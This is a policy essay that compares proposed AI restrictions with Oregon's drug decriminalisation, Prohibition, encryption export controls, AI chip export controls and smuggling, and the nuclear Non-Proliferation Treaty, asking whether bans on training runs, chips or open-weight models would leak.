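Oregon is often cited as evidence that lifting drug bans does not reduce harm. In November 2020, 58 percent of its voters approved Measure 110, which from February 2021 replaced criminal penalties for carrying a small amount of heroin, methamphetamine or another drug with a $100 fine. People could avoid the fine by calling a health hotline, but few did. Public drug use became more visible and overdose deaths climbed. In 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again from 1 September, punishable by up to 180 days in jail.

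Studies disagree about whether Oregon's law increased overdose deaths. Noah Spencer (2023) compared Oregon with a weighted average of other states and estimated that the law led to 182 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23 percent. Spruha Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a similar method and found no effect in the first year. Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) noted that fentanyl reached the western states at about the same time as the new law, and they found no link between the law and the deaths after accounting for fentanyl's spread. Their explanation is more convincing because fentanyl had already caused a similar surge further east, in states that kept their criminal penalties.

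Measure 110 also tested only part of the argument, because it stopped the police from arresting users but left selling illegal. Oregon's dealers still could not settle disputes in court, buyers still had no quality control, and smugglers still had a reason to prefer the strongest product. The experiment suggests that decriminalising possession does little to fix an illegal market, but it provides almost no evidence about legal, regulated sales, which the United States chose for alcohol in 1933.

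### The conditions, and whether AI meets them

The worst cases shared three conditions. Millions of people wanted the product, so punishing them all was impossible. Many small producers could make or sell it, so another took over whenever the police closed one down. The product was also easy to hide. Australia's heroin trade did not have many small, easily replaced importers, and a reduction in supply there lasted.

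A ban on AI could cover training the most capable models, using a model through its developer's website, or running a published model on one's own computer. The three activities compare as follows.

| Activity | Mass demand | Many small producers | Easy to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and selling alcohol in the 1920s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Importing heroin into Australia around 2000 | Yes, from a small minority | No | Yes |
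| Training a leading AI model | No | No | No, at present |
| Using a model through its developer | Yes | No | Partly |
| Running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, since anyone can copy it | Yes |

Training a leading model meets none of the conditions today. The public wants to use models, but only a few companies and governments want to train leading ones. Training takes thousands of scarce chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity. If one laboratory closed, small ones could not replace it, although a rival state might. A halt to large training runs would therefore probably not lead to anything like bootlegging soon.

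The answer could change. If the computation needed for a run falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a run that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 40 in five years, few enough to fit in a back room. Chips that a halt left in legal use would also be a tempting source for illegal runs, as industrial alcohol was for bootleggers.

Running open-weight models meets all three conditions, and a ban would probably shift much of their use to unlicensed copies. Some of the harms of Prohibition would follow. Users could no longer rely on a reputable publisher, and they would be as unlikely to notice a tampered model as drinkers were to taste wood alcohol. They might also favor stronger products, as drinkers did under Prohibition. If the penalty is the same for any unlicensed model, users have little reason to choose a weak one, though the better hardware that stronger models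 need would discourage some of them.

An illegal market in AI models is less likely to be violent than the one in alcohol was. Bootleggers fought over territory, deliveries and stock, because stolen whisky was lost to its owner. Someone who copies a model leaves the owner's copy intact, and people who can get a model for free don't need a dealer.

The OxyContin case is most relevant to restrictions on models that people use through their developers. If one company makes its model refuse more requests, some of its users will switch to other models, as some pill users switched to heroin. Whether this makes things worse depends on what they switch to. Heroin was more lethal than the pills it replaced. An open-weight model is usually somewhat less capable than the leading commercial ones, so a would-be attacker who switches to one may be less dangerous for a while, but the model's developer cannot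 see what he is doing with it or close his account. A company would drive away few users by refusing requests that few honest people make, but it would send many to unmonitored models by refusing common and mostly harmless requests, such as medical questions or security testing.

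## Do controls on software and chips leak in the same way?

Unlike a bootlegger, who had to make or carry every bottle he sold, anyone with one copy of a program can make a million more for almost nothing. Governments have tried to control software anyway. Until 2000 the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. This is the closest digital precedent for controls on AI models. AI chips are physical goods, so comparing chip controls with encryption controls helps show how much of the leakage comes from easy copying.

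### Encryption as a weapon

Before the 1970s hardly anyone outside government used encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly over an open line, and businesses began to want it. Vermeer recounts that the NSA feared losing its ability to read foreign messages, so it tried to stop public funding of the research and, when that failed, turned to the rules on arms exports. In 1979 it began talks with universities, which accepted limited security reviews of their work. That consensus collapsed as banks and shops came to need encryption online and felt shut out of the decisions.

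The export rules limited the strength of the encryption companies could sell abroad. An encryption key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for exported software in the mid-1990s, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Americans could buy 128-bit versions of the same programs, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible keys. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

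Stronger encryption products had a better chance of approval if the government could obtain the keys. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and the police could get both halves with legal authorisation. Hardly anyone outside government bought it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access.

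Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors began investigating in 1993 whether he had exported a weapon without a licence, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP, and convicting him would not have removed their copies.

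The courts did less to end the controls than people often suppose, and no appeals court issued a lasting decision that struck them down. In 1996 one federal judge upheld a ban on exporting a disk of encryption code, although the State Department had let a book containing the same code leave the country. Another judge ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, holding that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. Before it could, the Commerce Department in January 2000 let companies export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. In April another appeals court also held that code is protected speech.

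Vermeer judges that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the determined users the NSA worried about most could still get it. The controls also moved business abroad. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. The amount of useful intelligence the NSA gained from the delay is secret, so nobody outside government can say whether the controls did more good than harm.

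### The weak version outlived the rule

When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s many browsers abroad had only the weak, "export-grade" kind, so American websites had to accept it alongside the strong kind. After the export rules changed, many operators left the weak option on.

In March 2015 researchers in France, the United States and Spain announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade encryption. A vulnerable website would then send a 512-bit key, and a bug made several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accept a key they had not requested. A 512-bit key of this type is weak, because it has to be much longer than the type Doligez broke to be equally secure. Breaking it took about seven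 hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

Two months later another team announced Logjam, an attack that exploited a flaw in the agreement procedure itself, so even browsers without the Safari bug were at risk. It affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. Most of these used the same published number for their weak encryption, so after a week of computation on it the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Vermeer adds that in 2023 researchers found similar weaknesses in a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries.

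No large theft through FREAK or Logjam is known. The known harm is 15 years of unnecessary exposure and the cost of repairs. The rule caused this harm by putting a deliberately weak option inside a system everyone shared. It was meant to give weak encryption only to foreigners, but attackers could make Americans' connections use it too.

Some AI controls lack this cause. When Nvidia made slower chips for China to comply with American rules, nobody who owned a fast chip became less safe. The cause would be present if every chip had to contain a mechanism such as the computation monitors Dean Ball opposes. If such a mechanism also let the manufacturer switch chips off remotely, an intruder might use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

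### What the chip controls are for

American officials have given the chip controls several aims, and whether they have succeeded depends on which aim is used to judge them. The October 2022 rules were meant to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons programmes and surveillance. But a month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes. Controls meant to preserve a lead can succeed even if many chips leak, provided American companies have far more. Keeping chips from the Chinese army requires much tighter controls, because a military laboratory may need only a few thousand.

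The Trump administration added a commercial aim. When it relaxed the rules on Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that controlled sales to China would strengthen American technology. The argument for such sales is that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The November rule on rented computing tightened controls again. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided. BIS had earlier told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export.

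### How many chips got through

Early forecasts of AI chip smuggling were too low. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000. The most recent detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

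| Source | Period | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 forecast | Each year | Thousands | – | Tens of thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 | 140,000 | Several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 66,000 | 169,000 | 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 110,000 | 280,000 | 751,000 |

Since newer chips are faster, Epoch AI also converts its totals into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. It estimates 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 percent of the world's, and is roughly what the American company xAI had.

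The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, so the true total could be anywhere from 1.25 to 10 times the known one. Epoch AI checks its result by estimating sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders, and gets a similar answer. But that method is partly based on the CNAS model, so the agreement between the two organisations' estimates is weaker support than it looks.

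The documented cases add up to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from two sets of allegations. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies diverting chips. In the other, American prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, a server maker, over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company that allegedly sent most of them to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers arrived there. In a smaller case, which Epoch AI counts as 1,776 chips, the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty. Singapore also charged three men in 2025 over transactions worth $390 million.

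These cases became public after years in which the penalties were small compared with the profits. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three deals reported in the press, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training models, though the figure could be anywhere from 1 to 40 percent.

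The Institute for Progress more recently estimated that smuggled chips provide 22 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Excluding the roughly one quarter of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, the smuggled share is 29 percent, close to Epoch AI's estimate of a third. So the controls have leaked a great deal, but they have still left China with far fewer chips than its companies would otherwise have bought.

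### Licensed sales to China

Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China case by case. Before that, it refused nearly all of them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the main conditions are that sales to China may not exceed half of what Nvidia ships to American customers, an outside laboratory must test them in the United States, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff as the chips pass through the country.

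In July Kessler told Congress that exports under the policy had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The Chinese government was restricting imports to help its own chip makers.

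Licensing can also leak when officials approve the wrong buyer. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation that found the Commerce Department had cleared dozens of companies with questionable connections. The listed address of one, New Matrix, was an empty building.

The November rule on rented computing had effects within weeks. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, postponed the planned November release of its next model, GLM-5.5, and Reuters reported that the rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million lease on a data centre in Indonesia. The rule has also affected people it was not aimed at. Its licence requirement does not cover small amounts of computing, but distributors have reportedly refused to supply anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese customers. According to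 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers in Israel and some other countries face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

### How far behind open models are

BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, including a planned software control that would have required a licence to export the parameters of the most powerful unpublished models. The United States therefore restricts the chips used to train a model but not the finished model, which costs almost nothing to copy.

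How much this matters depends on how close published models come to the best private ones. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap at a few months at most. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it found an average lag of about three months. Another comparison found that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. Because the methods differ, open models may not have caught up as much as the fall from a year to three months suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan's figure is at the low end of these estimates.

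All these figures may understate the lag that matters for security. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which can make a trailing model look closer to the leaders than it is. The lag is also measured from the date a leading company releases a model, though the company may have used it internally for months. And the same lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. If a year's progress turns a model that can assist a hacker into one that can replace him, a six-month lag is a large gap.

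### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Critics of the chip controls often say that they backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Their usual example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower data exchange between chips. The engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage that exchange. They would have had much less reason to do this with unrestricted chips, so the controls did change how they worked. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and failed experiments.

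Other savings came from elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 activates only a small part of its network for each word it processes, a technique that researchers at Google had developed years earlier. Costs were also falling across the industry, by about threefold a year according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual decline. His company competes with DeepSeek and he supports the controls, but he is not the only source for the trend he described.

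Chinese companies have also behaved as though they would much rather have the restricted chips. Of 22 notable models that CNAS could trace to purely Chinese developers by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly trained models in foreign data centres, and Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract for one in Japan. DeepSeek's chief executive calls the chip controls the biggest barrier to Chinese progress, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for such controls. Efficient methods spread quickly because developers publish them, and a company with ten times the chips can use them too. Scarcity probably made Chinese engineers more inventive about a few problems, but there is little evidence that it left them further ahead than they would have been with free access to chips.

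The claim that controls push China to make its own chips, a form of displacement, is stronger. David Shin, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, expects the restrictions to speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. The chip historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, replies that Huawei, China's best hope, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, because it cannot buy the most advanced Dutch manufacturing machines. Both may be right, since Shin describes a long-term effect and Miller describes next year. China had begun subsidising its chip industry heavily by 2014, long before the controls. Its refusal to let in the H200s suggests that it will now pursue self-sufficiency even when Washington is willing to allow the sales.

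### Bottles, chips and files

The economics of black markets apply to chips too, but chips resemble liquor less than the smuggling figures suggest, and published software less still.

| | Liquor in the 1920s | Advanced AI chips | Published software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding it | Easy in small amounts | Easy for a few chips, hard for a large data centre | Very easy |
| Producers | Thousands of stills | A few designers, who mostly rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC | One is enough |
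| Cost of another copy | Ingredients, labour and transport | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing |

Because so few companies make advanced chips, there is a record of the original sale of every smuggled chip. An investigator who catches one dealer can often trace his earlier deals, which is why Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for smuggled chips than for drugs. Nobody can replace a lost supplier by setting up a small chip factory, as Chicago's gangs could by setting up a brewery. Chips also lose their value within several years as faster ones appear, so smugglers have to keep bringing in new ones.

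Controls on software and chips leak differently mainly because software is so easy to copy. Suppose the authorities stop nine out of ten attempts to get round a control. If smugglers try to move 100,000 chips, about 10,000 arrive, and the control has worked fairly well. If 20 people each try to take one forbidden program abroad, the chance that the authorities stop them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. In the other 88 percent of cases at least one copy gets out, and anyone can then copy it. A control on software therefore has to be almost perfect, while a control on chips can be useful even if many get through. Secrecy can still protect a model that its developer has never published, but only until the first theft.

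The encryption rulings are another obstacle to a US ban on open-weight models. A developer could argue that a model's parameters are speech, as Bernstein argued about his program. Judges might not agree, because people can't exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers as programmers do by reading source code. A company that rents out chips would have a much weaker speech claim.

Smuggling would make a halt to large training runs harder to enforce, because governments would need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI's middle estimate implies that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s went to places the exporters did not approve. But the American government opposed this smuggling and the Chinese government did not. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have to hide them only until they cross the border, whereas bootleggers had to hide whisky until someone drank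 it. If China signed a treaty and wanted it to work, its police could search for the smuggled chips in Chinese data centres, where most of them probably are. The leakage so far is therefore a better guide to what happens when the United States acts alone than to what would happen if both countries enforced a halt.

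## Can unequal rules last? The nuclear nonproliferation treaty

If the United States and China agreed to halt large training runs and search for smuggled chips, they would be asking more than 180 other countries to follow rules the two had written. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons, has worked in a similar way for 56 years. Governments called this unjust before the treaty came into force, yet 191 states have joined it and only North Korea has left.

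### The bargain, article by article

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) provides the full text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Six of the treaty's eleven articles make up the core of the bargain.

| Article | What it requires or allows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states may not give the bomb to anyone or help others to make it | Nobody |
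| II | All other members may not make, acquire or seek help with nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors |
| III | Those other members must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. No member may export such material, or equipment for making it, to a state without the bomb unless the material comes under inspection | IAEA inspectors |
| IV | Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help others with it must do so | Nobody |
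| VI | Every member must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | Nobody |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests | Nobody, though it must give the Security Council its reasons |

Inspectors can check whether Brazil has diverted uranium, but nobody can measure whether the five nuclear-weapon states are pursuing disarmament negotiations in good faith, as Article VI requires. Article VI also sets no deadline. The division between the five and everyone else is hard to undo. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other country can join them. Under Article VIII, each of the five can block any amendment.

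Countries without nuclear weapons could once apply pressure because the treaty's members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely and adopted a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) describes how later conferences added 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point plan in 2010. The first of the 13 steps, bringing a worldwide ban on nuclear tests into force, still has not happened.

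### "Nuclear apartheid"

When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained. The IAEA's copy of the text lists India, Brazil, Argentina and France among the abstainers. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

India made the best-known case against the treaty. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the five nuclear tests India had carried out that May. He wrote that the nuclear powers "preach to the have-nots to have even less", and asked why deterrence would not work for India if it keeps Western countries safe. He argued that American weapons still protected many countries that had renounced the bomb, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, while Africa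 and southern Asia had no such protection. He added that China had helped Pakistan develop a bomb, in violation of the treaty, and had not been penalised.

Singh thought the 1995 extension made matters much worse because it permanently legitimized the five arsenals. Otherwise, he thought, India could have accepted having the ability to build weapons without building them.

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued against four reasons Western experts gave for the division: poor countries could not afford the bomb, deterrence would be unstable among them, their engineers could not keep it safe, and their governments were not mature enough to be trusted. He called this way of thinking nuclear orientalism, after Edward Said's term for the Western habit of portraying the East as irrational. He replied that the existing nuclear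 powers had the same faults, including accidents with their own weapons. Inkstick's *Oriental is for rugs not for foreign policy* applies his argument to how Americans now talk about North Korea and Iran.

Gusterson's criticism is a good answer to anyone who thinks the five deserve their weapons. But the case for limiting the number of nuclear powers does not depend on the five being wiser than other states, because every additional arsenal adds to the risk of an accident, a theft or a war.

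It is also doubtful that the treaty's discrimination caused India's tests. Singh's history starts with China's attack on India in 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964, and a fairer treaty would have removed those worries only if China had disarmed. An Indian critic in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that India was safer in 1998 than a decade earlier because its relations with China had improved, and that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid was an excuse. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus that India needed the weapons for its security and to a public wish for international recognition. The treaty's inequality gave India a respectable reason not to join, and because it had not joined, it broke no promise by testing. Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month.

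### Exceptions and an equal alternative

India later got much of what the treaty offers without joining. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, was formed in response to India's first test in 1974. In September 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India from its rule against selling to countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and to continue its pause in testing, and it kept its weapons. The head of the IAEA supported the deal because it brought more reactors under inspection. But it also gave India the peaceful trade that other states had received for agreeing not to build the bomb. Pakistan wanted the same exemption but did not get it. From 2009 it blocked talks on a treaty to stop the production of bomb material, citing India's exemption among its reasons.

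Israel has never joined the treaty and neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, though experts count it among the nine states that have them. Arab governments accepted the 1995 extension partly because of the resolution on the Middle East, which would require Israel to disarm. They have made little progress toward that goal since. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document of a review conference over a proposal for a meeting on the subject.

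Frustrated by all this, 122 states adopted a different treaty in July 2017. It bans everyone from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 members and another 26 signatories. South Africa, which is chairing the conference, built six warheads under apartheid and then dismantled them. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) quotes the country's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, as saying that greater instability makes disarmament more urgent.

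The ban treats all states equally, as Singh demanded, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. It mostly binds countries that had already renounced the bomb. The nuclear powers signed the 1968 treaty because it let them keep their weapons, and without that concession the treaty could not have had their export controls and inspections.

### Nine nuclear powers, not 25

Kennedy renewed his campaign warning as president, saying in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk magazine that Kennedy was drawing on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara expected eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more might follow as the bomb became cheaper.

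That study is a better starting point than Kennedy's warning because it lists specific countries. Four states already had the bomb in 1963, so McNamara's forecast implied 12 by 1973. The actual number was six. Only China and Israel had joined, both before the treaty opened for signature. India tested in 1974, and South Africa later built its six warheads. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American nuclear security group that supports the treaty, credits the treaty and the controls built around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear powers. McNamara's list suggests that the number prevented by the 1970s was closer to half a dozen, though the effect may have grown as the technology spread.

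Even half a dozen would be a large achievement, but the treaty deserves only part of the credit. Robichaud compares it in its early years to a white picket fence. He attributes much of the success to American and Soviet protection of their allies, who had to give up the bomb in return, and to export controls and the threat of sanctions or force. He thinks a growing belief that respectable countries do not build nuclear weapons may have mattered most. After India's 1974 test, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might go nuclear, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

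### Did joining the treaty change anything?

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out supporters' argument that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is true, but it covers only finished weapons. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, and North Korea secretly extracted plutonium before it left the treaty and then tested a bomb.

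The larger difficulty is that countries chose whether to join, and those with no interest in the bomb had the least reason to refuse. Suppose there are 100 countries. Eighty feel safe, and each has a 1 percent chance of ever trying to build the bomb. The other 20 feel threatened, and each has a 25 percent chance. All the safe countries and ten of the threatened ones join a treaty that has no effect. The 90 members would then make 3.3 attempts on average, a rate of 3.7 percent, and the ten outsiders would make 2.5, a rate of 25 percent. The outsiders' rate would be almost seven times the members' solely because of who joined.

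Real countries behaved somewhat like this. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all decided to give up the bomb before they joined the treaty. South Africa joined in 1991, after it had dismantled its warheads. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after they had ended their rivalry and begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each government's willingness to accept such commitments from its record on other agreements, then compared members with outsiders that had been about as willing to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu think that inspections discourage cheating by reducing uncertainty about what other countries are doing, and that domestic politics also helps hold governments to their promises.

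This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it is not conclusive. A government's general attitude to treaties may not indicate how much it wants a bomb. Very few countries have tried to build one, so reclassifying two or three cases can change a result. Almost every country has now joined the treaty, so there are hardly any non-members left to compare with members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies with differing results and discusses whether statistics can answer the question.

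The comparison could also make the treaty look weaker than it is. Its export rules cover sales to non-members, so they made it harder for India and Pakistan to build a bomb too. The treaty probably had a moderate effect of its own and a larger one through the inspections and export controls that developed around it.

### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

Article IV's promise of nuclear technology made the treaty less unequal, but it may also have undermined the treaty's purpose. India's 1974 explosion used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. This sharing predated the treaty and was the kind that Atoms for Peace encouraged.

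In *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann examined about 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation. Countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes later, particularly if they also faced military threats. Civilian help trains scientists and supplies equipment, so a bomb costs less to build if a leader becomes frightened years later. Another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig, blamed a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

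Nicholas Miller, of Dartmouth College, replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the link between nuclear power and weapons is overstated. He accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country more able to build a bomb, but argues that it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and gives the country something to lose if suppliers cut it off. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but cancelled the purchase after the United States threatened to withhold finance for a nuclear power station.

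The two findings can be reconciled because Fuhrmann counted cooperation of all kinds, including research reactors and training, while Miller studied countries with programmes to generate power. A supplier can threaten to cut off the imported fuel that a power station depends on, but it cannot take back training. Help is therefore safest when the supplier can withdraw it, though recipients like that kind least.

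### The bargain in 2026

The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by about four-fifths since the 1980s, so the nuclear powers did not simply ignore Article VI. But the reductions have stopped. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons, and China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are adding to theirs, according to *A Broken Bargain?* by the British think tank BASIC. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia offered to keep to the old limits for another year, but the United States did not reciprocate. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised talks on nuclear risks when they met on 19 November but announced no cuts or limits, according to *Šen-čen*, a Slovak blog post by Nanias (2026).

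The treaty's members held their five-yearly review in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document. They had also failed in 2015 and 2022, and never before had three reviews in a row failed (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The United States insisted on a sentence faulting Iran. Iran refused, and diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that it also objected because the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear plants. The drafters had already cut passages on North Korea and a direct call for a successor to New START. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement.

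Analysts disagree about how much this matters. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting one regional quarrel decide the outcome. Chatham House thinks another dispute might have wrecked the conference if the one over Iran had not. BASIC thinks the deeper cause is that the nuclear powers demand restraint from others while abandoning their own. *The fault lines that persist* (Khotcholava, 2026), published on 25 November by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

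The three failures were over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, so inequality was not the immediate cause of any of them. Israel's position outside the treaty did play a part in 2015 and 2026. Inspections continue. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) argues that the lack of an agreed document is a poor measure of the treaty, since most members remain committed to it.

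Countries without nuclear weapons have stayed committed to the treaty because they gain most from their neighbours' restraint, whatever the five recognised nuclear states do. Argentina is safer because Brazil has no bomb, and leaving the treaty in protest at American missiles would not make it safer.

The treaty's unequal rules have done damage more slowly. Scheinman (2021), a former American envoy on nonproliferation, describes a long dispute over whether disarmament by the nuclear powers makes other countries more willing to accept controls. Brazil's record is some evidence that it does. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA wrote stricter but voluntary inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, which about 140 states have accepted. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy rejected any further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. The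 unequal bargain has survived, but it has left inspectors with less access than they wanted.

### Who would be allowed frontier compute

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced in January 2025, was the closest any government has come to a worldwide division between AI haves and have-nots. It sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit.
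- About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, each faced a default limit equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. They could raise it by agreement with Washington.
- China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others could buy none.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. It objected, among other things, that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The rule was more unequal than the 1968 treaty in that none of the 120 countries had agreed to it and the United States promised no restraint in return. The rule formally ended in November 2026, but access remained unequal. Under the licensing rule issued that month, an Indonesian data-centre company may have to wait for a licence that an American competitor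 does not need.

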